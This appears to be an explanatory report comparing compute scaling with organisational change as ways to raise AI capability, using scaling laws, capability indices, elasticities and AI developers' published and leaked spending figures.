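# Computing power or reorganisation: comparing two ways to raise AI capability over several years

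## What counts as compute scaling, organisational change and capability

Developers can make an artificial intelligence (AI) system more capable by giving it more computing power ("compute") or by changing how people work together to build and use it. Compute scaling requires chips, electricity and rented data centres, all of which have known prices. Organisational change covers team structure, who makes decisions, how projects share chips and how a company fits AI into its daily work. Researchers have estimated some of the gains from each, but no published study appears to have compared the two to find which is cheaper.

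A research director planning over several years can spend the next dollar on renting more chips or on a reorganisation, where it covers managers' time, new internal software, severance and the work that goes undone while teams settle. The length of the plan matters because rented chips do their work in the month of rental, while a reorganisation costs most at the start and any return comes over later years.

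### Compute, algorithms and research effort

During training, an AI model learns by processing very large amounts of text and other data. *Training compute* is the computation used in the final run that produces a released model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5. *Experimental compute* is used for trial runs and research that do not produce the released model, such as training thirty small models to compare two ways of filtering text. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. *Inference compute* is used to run a model after training, whether to answer a customer or to power a coding agent, a program that writes and tests software for the developer's own engineers.

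Better algorithms produce more capability from the same hardware. Cunningham and colleagues define *algorithmic efficiency* as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, a 700-fold gain in efficiency by that measure.

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that doubles its training compute while its algorithms become three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. This measure puts chip purchases and research discoveries in the same unit, but it assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others suggesting that algorithmic progress has helped the largest training runs most. If that holds,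 a reorganisation that yields better algorithms may help little until the developer also pays for larger runs.

*Research effort* is a single index of the inputs used to find better algorithms: researchers, experimental compute and AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues measure its growth by weighting the growth of each input by its *cost share*, the fraction of the budget spent on it. If salaries take 30 per cent of research spending and headcount rises by 10 per cent with all else unchanged, research effort rises by about 3 per cent. Davidson (2026) distinguishes research labour from total research effort in *Updates from METR report*, a comment on a study by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. More labour, human or artificial, may add little to the total if experiments have to wait for chips.

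The index does not measure how a laboratory organises its research. Two laboratories with identical staff and chips would get the same score for research effort even if one ran half its experiments twice because its teams did not talk to each other. This suggests that better organisation would show up as a higher return to research, meaning more algorithmic progress from the same measured effort. In these accounts, any effect of organisational change is therefore mixed with luck and measurement error in the progress that the inputs do not explain.

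### Staff numbers, staff quality and arrangement

Discussions of AI progress use "people" loosely to mean the number of staff, their ability or how they are organised. A laboratory changes the number by hiring twenty more engineers, and the ability by replacing ten engineers with ten abler ones. It changes only the organisation if it keeps the same hundred engineers but lets each team start its own experiments, instead of having a central committee approve every one.

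Organisational change here means rearranging a given set of people, tasks and computing power without buying more. It excludes hiring more or better staff, which raises the wage bill every year, much as more chips raise the computing bill. A new arrangement has a transition cost and perhaps some upkeep. Crediting reorganisation with the work of expensive recruits would therefore make it look far cheaper than it is.

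Real decisions usually mix these categories, so the definition has to be applied case by case. Suppose a laboratory pays a very large sum to hire a celebrated researcher. This counts as buying staff quality, because the roster has changed. But if the new hire also ends the weekly approval meeting and everyone's experiments go faster as a result, that gain counts as arrangement, because the laboratory could in principle have had it without the hire. An outsider who sees only the hire and the later results cannot separate the two effects.

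When one owner merges two laboratories, as Google did with Google Brain and DeepMind in 2023, the merger need not add any chips. It may still let the owner pool chips for a larger training run than either laboratory could have done alone. Someone tracking released models would record this as growth in training compute, but the owner has no more chips than before, so the merger counts as organisational change. Buying an outside laboratory adds people and hardware to the buyer, so only the gain from combining them would count as organisational change.

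An internal market for chips is easier to classify. The company gives each team credits to bid for processor time. Since the total is fixed, any gain comes from moving hours away from low-value experiments, so the market counts as organisational change. It also takes staff time, because someone must build the bidding system and researchers must bid.

Tokens for coding agents are harder to classify. Vendors sell AI output by the token, a fragment of a word, so a company that buys more tokens is buying inference compute, even if the purchase changes how its engineers work. If the company also changes who checks the agents' code, so that the code no longer has to wait for two senior engineers, that change is organisational. The distinction is less clear for developers that run agents on their own chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement in which OpenAI reported that the share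 of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share could have risen because OpenAI bought chips for the agents, which is scaling, or because it took chips away from experiments, which is reorganisation of a given stock, and the published figure doesn't show which.

### Model capability and realised capability

The kind of capability that reorganisation changes also depends on who reorganises. An AI developer reorganises in the hope of raising *model capability*, which is what a model can do under test conditions. A bank or hospital that reorganises around a licensed AI system leaves the model unchanged but changes *realised capability*, which is what the organisation achieves with the model in its actual work. For example, two insurers might license the same model, and one might settle claims in half the time because a single clerk can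 approve the model's draft, while the other sends it through three departments. A developer's reorganisation can affect both kinds of capability, because its researchers use its own models and what they achieve with them feeds into the next one.

Benchmark results, which come from standard sets of test problems, can differ widely from performance in practice, even inside the companies that build the models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their own internal use. At an 80 per cent success rate, he estimated that models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. The benchmark extrapolations were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.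 Part of the gap arises because the benchmark times are based on how long generally skilled programmers take, while an expert in the particular field may work up to ten times faster, by an estimate that Naam mentions. Even a tenfold correction would leave the benchmark extrapolations three or four times longer than the company figures.

Such a gap can arise even when the organisation is not at fault. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. A model might excel at optimising code but be poor at most office work, however well the office is run. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Weak models, badly organised firms and slow adoption could each explain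 this result.

### Two measures and their limits

A model's measured capability depends on how it is tested. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with one harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With the benchmark's neutral harness it scored 62.7 per cent, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the top, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

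Epoch AI's remedy is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. It infers how hard each benchmark is from the models tested on more than one of them. The scale is linear, and its zero point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and 16 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

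A single overall score can hide uneven performance across domains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a lower overall score but reaches 167 in software engineering. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, that highly specialised models may score low, and that old scores shift slightly whenever new results are added.

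Estimates of the rate of progress are even less robust. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's 2026 study of Anthropic found scores on the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. With a range that wide, reorganisation would need to have a large effect to be detectable.

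The other common measure is METR's *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50 per cent. METR times people on software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time. When Epoch AI launched its index, a rise of five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

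A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person new to the project, not how long the model works alone. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria for success, so a model with that horizon cannot necessarily do any two-hour job a manager gives it. The estimates are imprecise too. A January note by one of the measure's main authors (METR, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It also reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires a model to operate a computer by sight. METR (2026) added in March that fitting other reasonable curves would cut recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent, and METR labels values above 16 hours as unreliable on its tracker. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were describing the capabilities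 that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### Capability per dollar, at the margin

*Cost-effectiveness* means the capability that the next dollar buys, given everything already spent. This marginal return can be far from the average return. METR's July 2026 note on metrics of agent ability cites AlphaCode, a DeepMind programming system that solved close to none of its problems at the first try, over 15 per cent with a thousand tries each and over 30 per cent with a million. If we round these figures to 0, 15 and 30 per cent, the first thousand tries added 15 percentage points and the next 999,000 added another 15, so each later try added about a thousandth as much. A buyer who looked only at the average return would keep spending on more tries long after the money could do more elsewhere.

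Economists describe such returns with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed:

ε = (percentage change in output) / (percentage change in input)

An invented laboratory spends $1 billion a year on experimental compute, and the elasticity of its research effort to that compute is 0.4. Another $10 million buys one per cent more compute, which raises research effort by 0.4 per cent. Doubling the compute multiplies effort by 2^0.4, or about 1.32. If the compute budget were $2 billion with the same elasticity, the same $10 million would buy only 0.5 per cent more compute and raise effort by 0.2 per cent.

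Suppose a reorganisation that also costs $10 million would raise effort by 0.3 per cent. Over one year, it would raise effort less than compute at the smaller budget and more at the larger one, and the *crossover point* lies between them. But if the gain from the reorganisation lasts three years while the $10 million of chip rental lasts one, the reorganisation is the better choice at the smaller budget too. The example favours reorganisation in one respect, since a bigger laboratory probably costs more to reorganise.

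The zero point of the ECI is arbitrary, so a percentage change in the index has no meaning. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define capability as the exponential of the index. An elasticity of 5 would then mean that 10 per cent more compute adds about half an ECI point.

Some elasticities can be estimated from a firm's budget. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a firm minimises its costs, and doubling every input doubles research effort, each input's share of costs equals its elasticity. If a firm doesn't meet these conditions, the shares reflect only what managers believe about returns. Elasticities also change with the mix of inputs, and how quickly they change depends on how easily one input can replace another. Budgets can't be used to estimate the elasticity of arrangement, because firms don't buy it by the unit. Its effect has to be estimated by comparing output before and after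 a change, or between similar organisations.

A developer's gain is still measured in ECI points and an insurer's in settled claims, so the two can't be compared directly. One of the metrics in METR's note avoids this problem by measuring how much money it takes to reach a fixed score. If a firm needed $100 of computing and staff time to complete a task to a given standard, and needs $70 after it reorganises, it saves $30 a task, which it can compare with the price of a better model. The costs must include everything, such as running experiments as well as the model's own computing. The method also needs a standard that both options can reach. METR's note cites evidence that new models improve mainly by handling tasks that older ones could not do reliably. If no arrangement of people gets the old model to the required score, the saving has no finite value.

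## What AI developers spend on computing and on people

AI developers rarely publish how they divide their budgets. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose detailed accounts when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Anthropic did the same in the United States that autumn. OpenAI's figures come from leaked documents. These figures are indirect evidence of marginal returns, since a company that expected far more from extra chips than from extra staff would presumably move money from staff to chips.

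### Anthropic's accounts

The most detailed figures for a leading developer come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026, then added third-quarter results on 2 November and a price range for the shares on 10 November.

In 2025, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, about three times as much as in 2024. This was 58 per cent of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), a Reuters report based on an early view of the prospectus. Compute spending reached $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, almost four times the $2.33 billion of a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Sacra, a private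 research firm, puts the third quarter alone at $9.86 billion.

Staff cost much less than computing. Anthropic spent $4.8 billion on personnel in the first nine months of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). The third-quarter bill was $1.71 billion, or about $107,000 a month for each of some 5,300 employees. TechRadar estimates that nearly two-thirds of that was stock compensation, meaning pay in shares or rights to buy them.

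| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Staff, including stock | Compute spending per dollar of staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $2.05bn | $0.49bn | $4.2 |
| January–June 2026 | $8.95bn | $3.1bn | $2.9 |
| July–September 2026 | $9.86bn | $1.71bn | $5.8 |

The compute figure for 2025 and the staff figure for the first half of 2026 are differences between reported totals for longer periods.

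These totals cover the whole company, including the chips used to answer customers' requests. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude accounted for at least $5.93 billion of the compute bill in the first half of 2026, up from $1.20 billion a year earlier. Serving paying customers accounted for $2.38 billion, up from $1.02 billion. These internal uses therefore account for most of the growth. The split is partly an estimate because Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides them between training, research and customers.

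### OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI's research and development (R&D) spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, as TechSpot reports from accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained. It exceeded the company's revenue in both years. Of the 2025 sum, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing power. If all of that money paid for computing power, at most 45 per cent of the R&D budget went to staff and everything else. Payments to other cloud companies would lower that share.

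Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, or 64 per cent of the R&D total in the leaked accounts. Epoch AI based the estimate on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. OpenAI had spread its research compute costs over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it doubled a reported $1 billion to $2 billion.

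The Chinese companies are far smaller but divide their spending similarly. In Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute, $38 million on compute for customers and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute, $9 million on compute for customers and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. MiniMax thus spent 3.8 times as much on compute as on staff, and Z.ai 2.7 times as much. These ratios are close to Anthropic's in early 2026, even though Anthropic spent about 80 times as much per month on compute and staff as MiniMax.

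Epoch AI's breakdown also covers Anthropic in 2025, but it predates the prospectus and relies on press reports of the company's projections. Its estimate of total compute spending, $6.8 billion, was only 7 per cent too low, but its estimate of total expenses, $9.7 billion, was almost $3 billion too low. The $2.9 billion in its "staff" row is the difference between these two estimates, so it includes marketing and other costs as well as salaries. The same subtraction with the prospectus figures gives about $5.3 billion.

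### How little goes to the final training run

An R&D compute budget covers the final training run of each released model and the experiments that come before it. Only the experiments count towards research effort, so a comparison of spending on researchers and on their experiments has to exclude the final runs.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models the companies never released.

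For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total R&D compute from the share prospectuses and estimated the cost of the final runs. They divided the number of arithmetic operations in each run by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplied by an hourly rent of $1.50 to $3. They assumed chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their theoretical speed during the main phase of training. To allow for the delay between spending and release, they matched each year of spending with the models released one quarter later.

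The estimates have wide margins of error. A single video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40 per cent of MiniMax's final-run total, and it could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the company's share falls to about 12 per cent, though that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. At the same range of rents, the run would have cost about $130 million if all the lowest values are used and about $1.2 billion if all the highest are used.

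Even so, final runs would make up most of the spending only if they cost more than twice the central estimate at MiniMax, and more than four times at OpenAI and Z.ai. This matters for reorganisation because managers decide project by project who may run which experiment. If about nine-tenths of a developer's R&D compute goes to experiments, better decisions about them could in principle save far more chips than making the final run more efficient. Companies behind the frontier may also be able to skip experiments by copying what worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

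### Why a cost share can equal an elasticity

Economists can estimate returns from such budgets if they assume that a firm gets its research effort as cheaply as possible. Suppose a firm produces research effort R by employing L researchers at a wage w and renting C units of experimental compute at a price r. One more researcher adds F_L to R, and one more unit of compute adds F_C.

At the cheapest mix, the last dollar adds the same effort whichever way the laboratory spends it:

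F_L / w = F_C / r

If the last dollar spent on hiring added more research than the last dollar spent on chips, the laboratory could move money from chip rental to hiring and get more research for the same budget. If λ is the cost of one more unit of effort, then w = λF_L and r = λF_C.

The elasticity of effort to researchers, ε_L, equals F_L × L / R. Multiplying both sides of w = λF_L by L therefore gives the wage bill, and the same step gives the compute bill:

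wL = λR × ε_L

rC = λR × ε_C

Cost minimisation alone implies that the ratio of a developer's spending on computing to its spending on people equals the ratio of the corresponding elasticities.

Calculating the elasticities themselves requires one more assumption, that doubling both inputs doubles effort. The two elasticities then add up to one, total cost is λR, and the wage bill divided by total cost is exactly ε_L. If researchers in a larger laboratory duplicate each other's work, so that doubling both inputs multiplies effort by only 1.6, the elasticities add up to 0.68. A staff share of 30 per cent would then imply an ε_L of about 0.2.

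Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 give a rough example. If final runs took a tenth of its research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, about $5.3 billion was left for experiments and internal use. If we also count all $3.1 billion of staff cost as research, staff took 37 per cent of the combined spending. On both assumptions, Anthropic's managers would expect 10 per cent more staff to raise research effort by about 3.7 per cent, and 10 per cent more compute to raise it by about 6.3 per cent. Many employees work in sales or administration, so the true staff share is lower. It would be 22 per cent if half the payroll went to research. The same calculation with the whole payroll gives a staff share of about 30 per cent for MiniMax and 31 per cent for Z.ai.

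The assumptions also imply a cost for extra research effort. If doubling every input doubles effort, one per cent more effort costs one per cent of the research budget, however the firm divides that budget between chips and people. For Anthropic in that half-year, that is roughly $84 million. A reorganisation that made the existing staff and chips one per cent more productive for six months would be worth about the same amount to the company, not counting the cost of carrying it out.

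### Where budgets and returns part

One critic of this method guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by 1.18. Those guesses imply elasticities of about 0.58 and 0.24, so if Anthropic minimised its costs, it would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The critic estimated the actual ratio at about 0.28, roughly a ninth of the predicted one, and concluded that one of the method's assumptions was probably wrong.

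An economist who had used the method accepted the general point. He replied that costs may not rise in proportion to quantities, since a laboratory pays extra to hire very quickly and a large buyer of chips may get a discount. He suggested that including past staff numbers in the statistical analysis could correct for some of this. He also offered better data from OpenAI, which reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. That ratio of salaries to research compute, 0.7, would shrink the gap to less than fourfold. But the $1 billion leaves out the $3 billion that OpenAI classed as training, much of which probably paid for experiments. If we use Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion and subtract the final runs, the ratio drops to 0.16 and the gap widens to about sixteenfold. The critic's figures for returns are also guesses, so the size of the gap is very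 uncertain.

Adjustment costs could explain part of it. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Experienced researchers have to take time from their own work to interview and train recruits, so each recruit costs more than the salary. A laboratory may therefore sensibly stop hiring even when researchers look cheap judged by salary alone. In that case, the staff share understates how much the firm expects additional people to contribute.

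Spending on chips also adjusts slowly. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute bill in any quarter depends partly on forecasts made more than a year before. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the staff share of its combined spending on staff and compute fell from about 25 to 15 per cent. Its managers are unlikely to have changed their view of research that much in three months, but the supply of chips did change. That supply included $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that these contracts cost significantly more than multiyear commitments.

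Much of Anthropic's compute budget for the coming years is already fixed. By 10 November it had commitments of $900.9 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The amount due that year is about 1.8 times what Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its third-quarter rate. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments because those contracts set no fixed amount. Anthropic can leave most of its largest contracts only if the supplier fails to deliver or breaks the terms. It can still choose whether to rent more chips, but it can't easily cancel those already on order to pay for something else.

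Scarcity of compute pushes the estimate the other way. The derivation assumes that a firm can buy as much compute as it wants at the going price, but Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. If another hour of chip time costs twice the average contract price, we should value research compute at $10.7 billion instead of $5.3 billion, and the staff share falls from 37 to 22 per cent. Chips may be worth even more than that to Anthropic, which earned nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If the customers it could not serve would have paid similar prices, each dollar of chips it kept for research cost it several dollars in lost sales.

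Pay reflects bargaining as well as research output. If a laboratory spends $20 million on researchers and $80 million on chips, and rival offers force it to double every salary to keep the same people, the staff share of spending rises from 20 to 33 per cent. One per cent more researchers would still add only as much research as before, so the new share overstates their contribution. The share understates it if the laboratory has to raise everyone's pay to attract one more recruit, because that recruit then costs far more than one salary.

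### Stock pay and AI labour

Stock compensation is the largest source of uncertainty in Anthropic's staff share. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) reports $2.2 billion of stock compensation in the first half of 2026, up from $286 million a year earlier. But by the end of June Anthropic had recorded no expense for its restricted stock units, which give employees shares only after certain conditions are met, including the IPO. If the IPO had closed on 30 June, Anthropic would have recorded another $2.9 billion at once.

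| Treatment of stock pay, January–June 2026 | Staff cost | Staff share of research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out all stock | $0.9bn | 14% |
| Count stock as Anthropic recorded it | $3.1bn | 37% |
| Add the whole $2.9bn of unrecorded restricted stock | $6.0bn | 53% |

All three rows count every employee as a researcher and use the same $5.3 billion of compute. The last row probably overstates the cost, since employees may have earned part of the restricted stock before January. But leaving stock out makes little sense, because Anthropic would presumably have had to pay more cash without it. The middle row is the most natural starting point, but accounting choices alone change the result almost fourfold.

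The market value of the stock would be an even worse guide. Employees' options were worth $98.2 billion more than their exercise price at the end of June, IBTimes UK reports. That is about twenty times the staff cost for nine months. Most of the gain presumably came from the rise in Anthropic's share price after it granted the options. The gain is a cost to other shareholders, but managers could not have known its size when they decided how many people to hire.

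The distinction between spending on computing and spending on people is even less clear when AI systems do research. Anthropic values its staff's use of Claude at the prices it charges customers. Rai (2026) reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that, by this measure, monthly use overtook monthly personnel costs, excluding stock, in April 2026. Those personnel costs averaged about $150 million a month in the first half of the year. The chips needed for that much use would have cost far less, perhaps $20 million a month if serving staff costs the same fraction of list price as serving customers. The accounts record this as compute, though Claude was writing code and running experiments that engineers would otherwise have handled. Internal use grew more than 250-fold between January and September, so a fall in the staff share of spending may partly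 reflect Anthropic paying for computing to do work that staff would have done.

The budgets indicate only roughly what developers believe. Developers act as if very large amounts of extra compute are worth paying for, and on most ways of counting they spend more on research compute than on researchers. Estimating the elasticity precisely would require the wage bill for research staff alone and the price of the last chip rented. Cunningham and colleagues list how R&D spending is divided among inputs as one of the biggest unknowns that AI companies could help to resolve.

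### Why reorganisation has no budget line

Accounts sort spending by what a company buys. A reorganisation mostly changes how a company uses people and chips it already pays for, so little of its cost is listed separately. Suppose forty managers at Anthropic spent a fifth of their time for three months designing a new structure. At the company's average staff cost, their time would be worth about $2.6 million, but the payroll would not change because Anthropic would have paid them the same salaries anyway.

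Lost output is even harder to find in the accounts. If a team waits two weeks to learn who now approves its experiments, the company pays the same wages and chip rent, and the only sign of the delay is that the research comes later. At $84 million for each per cent of research effort, losing one per cent for six months would cost over thirty times as much as the managers' time.

Departures can make a reorganisation look cheap at first. When a senior researcher resigns over a new reporting line, the company stops paying their salary immediately. Months later it pays for a recruiter and a successor, and colleagues spend time explaining unfinished work that the researcher understood best. An accountant would record the unpaid salary as a saving and the replacement as ordinary hiring, while the colleagues' time would remain part of the payroll.

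A laboratory pays no yearly bill for the way it is organised, so its budget cannot be used to estimate what managers expect from reorganising. Managers who keep the existing structure do not necessarily believe that reorganising would achieve little. They may expect a large gain but fear a larger disruption, or they may never have compared the two.

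## What more computing power buys

Computing power has a budget line, and researchers have measured part of what it buys. A developer can use it for a larger training run, which produces one better model, or for more experiments, which help researchers find algorithms that improve every later model. Using more compute for inference improves an existing model's answers, but the developer pays for it with every answer.

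The best-known argument for relying on computing power comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which looks back on decades of work in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton argued that in each field, researchers had built their own knowledge into their programs, and general methods that could use more computing power had eventually beaten those programs. His argument depends on computing getting steadily cheaper, and he did not estimate how much capability a given amount of computing power would produce.

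### From a larger training run to ECI points

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a run's compute to the finished model's prediction error. Researchers call this error *loss*. It is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The standard law for language models comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model named Chinchilla. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, state it as:

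L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, assuming the developer chooses the best balance between model size and amount of training text. The 1.7 is a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly. Ten times the compute multiplies the rest of the loss by 10^−0.155, or 0.70. A run of 10^24 operations leaves the loss about 0.20 above the floor, a run of 10^25 about 0.14, and a run of 10^26 about 0.10. The second tenfold increase adds ten times as many operations as the first but removes less loss, so each added operation reduces the loss by about a fourteenth as much.

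Loss is hard to relate to useful work, so the ECI is a better unit here. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it. The method assumes that a model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability, and that its score follows an S-shaped curve on either side of that point. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using data on compute or release dates. The resulting capability scores still rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

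Cunningham and colleagues put the slope of that line at about 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit of compute:

gain in ECI = 6.5 × ln(new compute / old compute)

Doubling the compute therefore adds 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2), and multiplying it by ten adds 15 points (6.5 × ln 10). If the time horizon doubles with every five points, a 15-point gain would take a model from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks.

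Fifteen ECI points is also about a year of progress at the frontier. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 20 points apart on the ECI and 0.68 or 0.84 units apart on the original scale, depending on the version of Sonnet. A yearly gain of 0.55 units therefore equals 13 to 16 ECI points.

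Cunningham and colleagues give no margin of error for the slope and do not state whether they held release dates fixed when they estimated it. Newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, so a simple comparison of old and new models would attribute to compute some of the gains that came from algorithms. Growth rates allow a rough check. If the frontier gains 15 points a year while training compute grows 4.5-fold, the slope depends on how fast algorithms improve at the same time.

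| Assumed yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied ECI points per log unit | Points from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 23 |
| Threefold | 5.8 | 13 |
| Tenfold | 3.9 | 9 |

The first row overstates the effect of compute, since algorithms have clearly improved too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of about a threefold improvement for the main phase of training and a tenfold improvement for the whole process of building a model. Their slope of 6.5 fits the threefold estimate fairly well, but it overstates the effect of compute by about 65 per cent if the tenfold estimate is right. Developers have also published little about their training compute since 2024, so it is hard to check whether the line has stayed straight.

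### Why the next point costs more and then gets cheaper

With a slope of 6.5, each additional ECI point takes about 17 per cent more compute, since e^(1/6.5) is 1.17. A developer that spent $100 million on a run would have to spend $17 million more to gain the next point, while one that spent $1 billion would have to spend $170 million more. At any given date, returns per dollar therefore fall as spending rises.

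The same score costs less over time. AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, the run that cost $100 million would cost $77 million a year later, and raising the score by one more point would cost another $13 million. If algorithms also became three times as efficient, these figures would fall to $26 million and $4 million. Spending one per cent more would still add 0.065 points, but a developer with the same budget would start from a higher score.

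Leading developers spend more despite this saving, because they use much more compute. A developer that quadruples its training compute in a year, using chips that provide 30 per cent more compute per dollar, spends about three times as much. Its next point then costs $51 million instead of $17 million.

Chip rental prices can also rise. By May 2026, the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30 per cent since January, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI buying so much capacity. For a developer renting at current prices, a reorganisation that frees a thousand chips was therefore worth about 30 per cent more in May than in January.

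### More experiments and longer answers

The gain from using more compute for experiments is much less certain. A commenter on an essay about algorithmic progress by Josephson, of the University of Chicago's XLab, guessed that the same researchers with a fifth of the compute would improve algorithms about half as fast. That implies an elasticity of 0.43, so doubling the compute would speed up progress by a factor of 2^0.43, or 1.35. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, they add 6.5 × ln 3, or 7.1 ECI points. Progress that is 35 per cent faster would add another 2.5 points in the first year.

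Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on its final run and $900 million on experiments. Doubling the run would add 4.5 points for $100 million, while doubling the experiments would add 2.5 points a year for $900 million. Real developers spend most of their research compute on experiments, even though these numbers clearly favour larger runs. One reason is probably the cost of serving customers. Under the Chinchilla law, a model with twice the training compute should be about 1.4 times as large, which makes every answer about 40 per cent more expensive. A better algorithm improves every later model and may make it cheaper to run. Some experiments are also trial versions of the large run, which might fail without them. The comparison also relies on the commenter's elasticity, which is only a guess.

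Inference compute can partly replace training compute. By one estimate, the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, raised capability as much as using about ten times the training compute would have, or 15 ECI points at the slope above. Reasoning models also cost much more to run.

AlphaCode's falling returns to repeated tries follow a common pattern. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, give a formula that often fits the results when a checker picks out a correct answer:

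log(share of problems solved) ≈ a × k^b

Here k is the number of tries, and a and b are negative. If a is −2 and b is −0.3, both invented values, a model solves 14 per cent of problems on the first try, 61 per cent within a hundred tries and 88 per cent within ten thousand. Making repeated tries also requires a reliable way to check the answers, which is often available in mathematics and programming but not in most office work.

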